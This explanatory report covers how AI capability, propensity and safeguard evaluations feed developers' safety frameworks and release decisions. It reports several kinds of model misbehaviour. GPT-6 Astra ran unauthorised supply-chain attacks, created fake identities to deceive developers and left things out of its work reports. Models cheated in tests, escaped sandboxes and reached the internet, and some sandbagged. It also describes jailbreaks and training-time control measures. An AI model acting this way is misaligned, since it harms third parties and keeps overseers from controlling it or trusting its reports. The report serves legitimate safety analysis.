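# Capability and propensity evaluations as the basis for AI deployment decisions and capability-tiered obligations

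## What do capability and propensity evaluations measure, and what decisions rest on them?

Evaluations are tests that developers, governments and independent researchers run on AI models to help decide what to do with them. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. A propensity evaluation tests what the model tends to do when it has a choice, and how often. A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits hold against people trying to get past them. The results now influence whether a company keeps training a model, lets its staff use it or sells it to the public. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both held back new models over problems of the kind these evaluations test for.

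Most of the evaluation effort goes into frontier models, the most advanced of the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defines a frontier model as one that is close to or above the average ability of the most capable existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of capabilities. More capable models can cause harm in more ways, and researchers understand novel ones less well. Because the definition is relative, a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, even though it remains as capable and as dangerous as before. In a study of how soon other models catch up, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, performed about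 as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

### One model under three kinds of test

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful case because testers have reported on its abilities, tendencies and protections. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model built a complete attack on a web browser. When the browser opened a single file, the attack escaped the sandbox (the compartment that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine. Astra also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets its "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards or duties apply.

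AISI reached a similar view of Astra's skill by a different method. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Astra compromised the network in all 11 completed runs, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Because of a set-up error, the models started further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login credentials. The runs therefore show what Astra can do once it has a foothold, but not whether it could have gained one.

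A model needs to succeed only once in an evaluation to show that it has a capability. For example, one genuine browser compromise proves that it can compromise a browser, even after a hundred failed attempts. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the tools, settings and computing budget in its list of what an evaluation has to specify. Repeated runs are still useful because they show how reliable an ability is and how much it costs to use. In Zero Energy, the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor.

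None of this shows whether Astra would attack a system without being asked to. AISI examined that before the model's release, in simulated security tests with a defined scope. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder corrupts software to reach its users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Along the way, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. With the filters on, the results would have reflected both the model's tendency to attack and how well the filters worked.

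The 29.2% rate applies to a particular set of situations and changes with them. When AISI told the model that anything not listed was out of scope, the rate fell substantially, though Astra still carried out an occasional full attack. The ranking reversed in OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra drew roughly half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol in that simulation, and that OpenAI considers Astra less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, because everyday coding work probably offers few openings for an attack on a third party, while AISI built scenarios that contained one. A customer would want to know the rate in the situations where the model will be used, and neither set of tasks is a random sample of those.

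Clean results also need careful interpretation. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent runs, a true rate of one in a hundred is still just about compatible with the data, and a widely used model may have millions of sessions. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report it published with the model. The card's change log states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Evaluation awareness is also a problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

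Now suppose that a criminal customer wants the browser attack. Whether Astra attacks things unasked doesn't matter, because he is asking. His obstacles are the model's refusals, the filters around it and any monitoring that might get him banned. OpenAI reported that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its refusals) better than Sol does, but any such result holds only against attackers who try about as hard as the testers did. If a filter stops 98% of attempts, a person who can make a hundred independent attempts still has an 87% chance of getting through at least once, unless someone notices and cuts him off.

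The effort evaluators put in can change what they find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. On further analysis, its team combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past the protections about half the time. A report written after the first look would have been wrongly reassuring. These protections shielded users from outside attackers, not the public from a malicious user, but effort matters in testing both kinds. AISI has since developed an automated method that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the effort needed to get past protections may be falling.

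A capability test can also provide evidence of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. In July 2026 AISI was measuring cyber capability on ranges, which are controlled networks that imitate real ones. According to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. AISI described the behaviour as sustained and new. AISI also counts "cheating" in its cyber tests, meaning any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attempted cheating as 12.6%, and every model that AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

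### Able, disposed and unprotected

For a model to cause serious harm, it must be able to do the damage, someone must be disposed to do it, and the safeguards must fail. The disposition may belong to a person misusing the model or to the model itself, acting without authorisation. OpenAI planned its protections for Astra around the same two pathways, malicious users and unauthorised action by the model. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also separates them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He ties misuse to the safeguards that developers put in place and how they test them. He says loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and how willing they are to hold it back.

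One can write the account as a rough product:

expected incidents ≈ N × d × a × f

Here N is the number of occasions the model is used, d is the chance that someone (or the model) attempts harm on a given occasion, a is the chance that the model is capable enough for the attempt to succeed if nothing stops it, and f is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. Nobody can estimate these numbers with confidence, especially d for would-be terrorists. The formula is still useful because the product is close to zero whenever one factor is close enough to zero. But the factors are not independent. AISI warns that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, so f can rise with a.

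When a model's ability is low, capability evidence alone can be enough to justify deploying it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers argue this. In a relative assessment, a developer shows that the new model is broadly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards. In a bottleneck assessment, it shows that the model does not supply the skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique for a novice attempting to make a biological weapon. If that bottleneck would remain even if everyone had access to the model, the model's propensities and filters hardly matter.

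Where those arguments fail, developers can simulate a large part of an attack and compare how well novices complete the steps with the model and with only other available help. The difference is called the uplift. Once the uplift is large, further capability tests can show which safeguards the model needs, but they can no longer provide reassurance. For this case, Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Deploying such a model requires very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that it will behave as intended.

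That shifts the burden of showing safety onto safeguard and propensity evaluations, whose favorable results are always provisional. They show only that a safeguard has held so far against the people who have tried to break it, or that a model has behaved well in the situations testers thought of. So the evidence for safety gets weaker as the stakes rise. AISI points out that a real attacker must still gain initial access to a network and then evade or outpace its defenders, but those barriers belong to the target and are outside the developer's control.

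### The decisions at stake

Decisions that draw on this evidence differ in how many people they expose to the model and how easily the developer can reverse them. The earliest is whether to start or continue training. Shevlane and colleagues argued that sufficiently concerning results should delay a planned training run or pause a current one. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that training was to resume only once the company was confident of additional safeguards. Developers can also delay training without such a finding. Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training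 of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei as saying that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. The model may already be writing the company's code, and Shevlane and colleagues suggested testing such models for the ability to slip subtle vulnerabilities into it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

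A developer can then offer the model to a restricted group, or to everyone. Each kind of evidence has held up a general release in 2026:

- Anthropic at first declined to release its Claude Mythos model publicly because of an ability, its skill at finding dormant software bugs. A version reached the public several months later, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*.
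- OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of a propensity. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, faults the model on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.
- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in the autumn because of a safeguard. Its misuse classifiers, Johnson reports, were not yet at the standard that the company thought more capable models require.

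Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the files of learned numbers that make it up, anyone who has them can remove the refusals and run the model without filters. Safeguard results from the developer's own service then no longer apply, and the developer cannot take the files back. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* makes this point about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released the weights of its v3.2 model in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests. The article judges that v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. The case that open weights are safe to release has to rest almost entirely on this kind of low-ability argument.

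The last decision is whether to withdraw a deployed model. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to keep reviewing a model after deployment, test it again when an update might raise the risk, and restrict or end its use at any time if new findings warranted it. A company that serves a model from its own computers can do this. Withdrawing a model whose weights have been published usually has little effect. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulates, although it was pulled after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material.

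### How the practice began

In May 2023, model evaluations mostly covered matters such as bias, truthfulness, toxicity and the recitation of copyrighted text. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al.), published that month, proposed extending them to risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit groups. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation (a model breaking out of its environment, earning money and running further AI systems). It paired tests for these capabilities with "alignment evaluations", which this report calls propensity evaluations.

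Few such evaluations existed when "Model evaluation for extreme risks" was published in 2023. ARC Evals, a non-profit team, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, and Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model had to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word. The paper warned that the evaluations it proposed could miss some abilities, that models might behave well only when tested, and that people might trust the results too much.

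Much of the field's later work follows their plan. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes a line of work that begins with that plan and includes tests of Google's Gemini models in five risk areas, tests of agents' ability to acquire resources and copy themselves, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. The Anthropic policy is an early safety framework, which is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions.

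In their 2023 paper, Shevlane and colleagues counted resistance to malicious users as part of alignment, but in practice evaluators now treat safeguards against misuse separately. AISI was already reporting on safeguards separately in May 2024 and published principles for evaluating them in February 2025. The separation makes sense, since a filter can fail even when the model behaves well.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports on all three. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model received a Critical rating for cybersecurity. Its alignment results were mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but it left out more when reporting on its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, which led OpenAI to change what it refuses. OpenAI also saw more signs of evaluation awareness than before. thezvi expects evaluations to grow more misleading as models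 improve, and so interprets the similar alignment scores as a decline.

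## How does a test result become a decision to release, restrict or hold back?

Developers write safety frameworks to decide in advance how they will respond to test results. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the evaluation group formerly known as ARC Evals. In most frameworks, the company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections will be in place before the company goes further. Getting from test scores to a conclusion about whether the model has that capability takes several steps, and companies use their own judgement at nearly all of them.

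### From a threat scenario to a signature

The process starts with a scenario for how harm could happen, such as someone with basic training in biology using a model to make and release a known pathogen. The company first decides whether its framework should cover that scenario. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe, which OpenAI takes to mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must not already be able to cause the harm with older tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the model capability that creates the danger.

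Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet all five conditions. Nuclear threats and a model's ability to survive and copy itself do not, so OpenAI studies them without setting thresholds. The measurement condition is practical, since a threshold is not much use if nobody can test for it, but it also means that a danger can go without a threshold because the science of testing for it is immature.

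The company then turns the story into a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quotes, each set a threshold for the scenario of an amateur with a pathogen, but they define it differently.

| Company | Who gets the help | What the help does | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly helps them obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
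| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningfully helps them create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1"), as quoted by METR | People with low to medium resources | Adds expected harm at severe scale in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |

The last column matters because, if every company compared its new model with the best one already on sale, many small steps could lead from harmless models to dangerous ones without any company ever crossing its threshold. A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's prevents this. Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, the best models of 2023, in its separate threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

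Testers can't run the real scenario, so they use tasks that stand in for parts of it. METR reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running uplift trials with novices, measuring how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public set of biology questions. Someone then has to judge what score a dangerous model would get. A model could answer every written question correctly and still be unable to help a beginner whose cell culture keeps dying.

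Because that judgement may be wrong and models improve between tests, a careful company leaves a margin for error. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in model scale between a model that passed its tests and the dangerous level. In October 2024 the company replaced that number with informal estimates of how far further progress might take a model. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer.

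In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests can miss new dangers or set off an alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. These are fair points, but outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a pass mark the company set before it knew the result.

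If the company judges that a model has crossed a threshold, it must apply safeguards. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented new route. For a model at High in biology, OpenAI must have protections against misuse before release, and security controls against theft during development. For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. A model at High in self-improvement requires only the security controls.

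At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the final decision is normally made by executives who are also responsible for the business. At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

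### What the companies promise and what they leave open

The three frameworks don't cover the same dangers. Google DeepMind has thresholds for harmful manipulation and for misalignment. OpenAI handles persuasion through its usage rules rather than its framework. Anthropic lists four thresholds: known biological and chemical weapons, new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None of them covers cyberattacks, so a model's cyber skills could take it to OpenAI's Critical level without crossing any Anthropic threshold. Yet Anthropic held back Mythos because of its cyber skills, so a company may act on a danger that its thresholds don't cover.

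Even when two companies cover the same danger, their thresholds can differ widely, as they do for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Its example assumes that computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A threefold acceleration could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

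Even the company that wrote a definition can have trouble applying it. In April 2026, Anthropic revised its research threshold to make clear that it meant double the progress, not double the productivity of researchers. In July it revised the threshold again to address a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this case would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That decision may be reasonable, but it means a model's tier can depend on how its developer interprets the threshold.

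OpenAI's promises are firmer on paper. It undertakes not to deploy a model at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its own advisory group assesses what is sufficient. At Critical, version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but leaves that standard to be written later. The missing standard became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company conceded its rules were outdated, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) and began preparing another version of the framework.

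OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic has made its promises depend even more on what others do.

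METR's comparison gives less detail on Google DeepMind. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and derives each one by identifying a route to severe harm, then working out the minimum set of abilities a model would need. METR counts it among the nine companies that state conditions for halting deployment and the eight that state them for halting development. But its biological threshold depends on "additional expected harm", which no test measures directly, so someone has to estimate how many more attacks would happen and how bad they would be.

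### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied them to levels of capability. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2024 and 2025 versions kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this as a general commitment.

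The policy now has two columns instead of one. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. For the threat of an amateur with a pathogen, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it already uses, including filters and measures against theft of the model. The second column lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors don't. At the threshold for automated research, for example, it recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but its own commitment is to ambitious research projects on security.

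Anthropic's main reason for dropping the lists of controls it had planned for future levels is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company concedes that this had not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Its second reason is that the lists were too rigid. It would rather ask a developer for a strong argument that the risk is low, without prescribing how the developer achieves that.

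Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) presented these measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, Karnofsky (2026) expected the retreat from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key promises if other developers did not make similar ones.

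Anthropic's policy still contains some commitments to delay, but only under narrow conditions. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not promise a delay when Anthropic is in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the situation that worried it in the first place.

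Anthropic's argument is strongest if a pause by one company would change only which company is in front. That may not be true, because a pause by a leading developer might put pressure on others or prompt governments to act. The old commitment also gave Anthropic a reason to finish its safeguards on time. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it added wording in version 3.1 to make this clearer. It also requires the board and the Trust to explicitly approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that competitors pose anyway. But being free to pause does not oblige Anthropic to do so, and outsiders cannot hold it to a pause that is optional.

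### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Test results often don't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protections, ASL-3, which it had reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule out the possibility, as it had for every earlier model. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the associated safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

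Simple arithmetic supports this. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, L the expected loss if it has it and the company adds no safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, applying them is worthwhile when

p × L > C

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 50, the company should add safeguards whenever p is above 1/50, or 2%. If the safeguards would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 4%. Either way, the company should add safeguards to many models that turn out to be harmless, because the loss from a miss is much larger than the cost of a false alarm.

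The rule also shows how good a test has to be before a clean result can justify going without safeguards. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model is over the threshold, and the tests would detect 80% of such models and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is over the threshold is still about 5%, well above the 2% bar. The tests would have to detect about 92% of such models to bring that chance below 2%. OpenAI is similarly cautious when a model may be sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below its ability. If OpenAI cannot find a way of testing that overcomes this, it uses a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

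The decision depends as much on how burdensome a measure is as on how uncertain the danger is. Filters on biology questions annoy some legitimate scientists and take computing power, but the company can still sell the model. Halting development is a much greater burden. If that burden is 20 on the same scale, the company should halt only when the probability is above 40%, even if a halt would prevent the whole loss. This difference may explain why developers have been quick to add filters under uncertainty and much slower to promise a halt. It also gives a company a reason to build safeguards early, since acting on a suspicion is less burdensome when the safeguards are ready.

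The same reasoning can justify extra reporting. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

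The rule is weak as a description of how companies decide, because they don't publish p or L for these decisions. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 3% chance or a 60% chance, and the two may call for very different responses. The phrase works well when the response is a filter that is worth having in both cases, but it is a poor guide to whether a company should stop training.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

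A single threshold also covers only one question, and developers usually apply it just once, right before release. That can be too late, as OpenAI learned in July 2026. During an internal cyber evaluation, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a review tied to release would not have covered it.

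OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators and engineers use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

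A threshold is based on what a model can do, but a safety case can also rest on other grounds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, distinguish three arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, controls would prevent the harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Once a model is too capable for the first argument, where it is and who is using it determine which of the other two a developer can support.

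OpenAI built that dependence into a three-stage system, which it set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, a 2026 article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the stages in detail.

During training, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's good behaviour to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without internet access, behind three layers of separation, and has teams of its own strongest models look for ways out. A central "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 20 September, an agent in training got a question out to an external chatbot through a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring detected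 this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. A faster switch can shorten such a delay only if someone gives the order. OpenAI now also stops work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

The second stage is internal deployment. Employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Isolation now offers little protection, so before a model gets this access, testers check how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it. A model that writes down its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Testers replay records of past coding work to see what the model does with them, and they also test for particular failures, such as getting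 around security restrictions. OpenAI runs the misuse filters in the same configuration as for the public and monitors all use of the model.

For external deployment, the third stage, OpenAI runs more tests of behaviour and safeguards, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes a system card. Outside testers examine the most capable models. Staff also review the warnings that monitoring raised during internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. This gives the final review a record of how the model behaved while people used it for real work, which a laboratory test can't provide. After release, OpenAI also investigates possible misuse across several accounts.

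If the evidence falls short at any stage, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release. The company expects the process to slow its releases, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The staged system is a clear improvement on a single test before launch, mainly because it also covers models that the public never sees. But OpenAI still writes the safety case, sets the standard for it and judges whether it meets that standard. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. A safety case's reliability depends on the people who look for faults in it, and most of the people described here work for the company.

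### How much the published frameworks pin down

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies how companies manage AI risk, tried to measure how much these documents commit a company to do. They scored all twelve frameworks published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each of the 780 resulting judgements includes a score, supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

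Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. To check whether their standard was realistic, Stelling and colleagues also scored an imaginary company that had adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It got 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by copying its competitors. Copying would help most in governance, where the median was 20% and the imaginary company scored 75%. The gap was smaller in risk analysis, at 17% and 39%, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but have to invent much of the risk analysis themselves.

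Some of the gaps directly affect how companies get from identifying a threat to making a decision. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and the 2% rule can't be applied without that limit. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" for the biggest decisions, including whether to pause, and often left unclear who could veto a release. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

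The benchmark behind the percentages comes from an earlier framework by Campos and others, and Campos is also an author of the study, so a company that disagrees with his approach will score badly. The benchmark also borrows from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their standards. The authors scored whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The ranking is also out of date in one important respect, because the highest scorer later rewrote its policy, in February 2026, and dropped its general commitment to pause.

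## Can a capability evaluation show that a model is unable to do something?

Much of what a safety framework permits, such as releasing a model without extra protections, depends on tests having found no dangerous ability. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because a test can miss an ability the model has, and nobody knows how often that happens in the tests that matter most. The chance of a miss depends on the tools and time testers gave the model, how hard the tasks were, whether the tasks worked properly, and whether the model was holding back.

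### How the set-up changes the score

A language model on its own only produces text. To find out whether it can attack a network or play a game, testers connect it to a scaffold (also called a harness), a program that gives the model tools, carries out its commands, returns the results and controls how much of the interaction history it receives. Elicitation means trying to bring out the model's full ability by choosing the scaffold, the prompts and the number of attempts, and sometimes by training the model further.

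Poor elicitation can hide most of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

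GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show a similar dependence in a much stronger model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by exploring. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its private reasoning between moves and compressed the history of long games so that it could keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

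| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. A tester who had used only the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5%. Spending more would not have fixed the low score, since the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 and the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098.

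OpenAI had already traced the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a large effect in the same direction.

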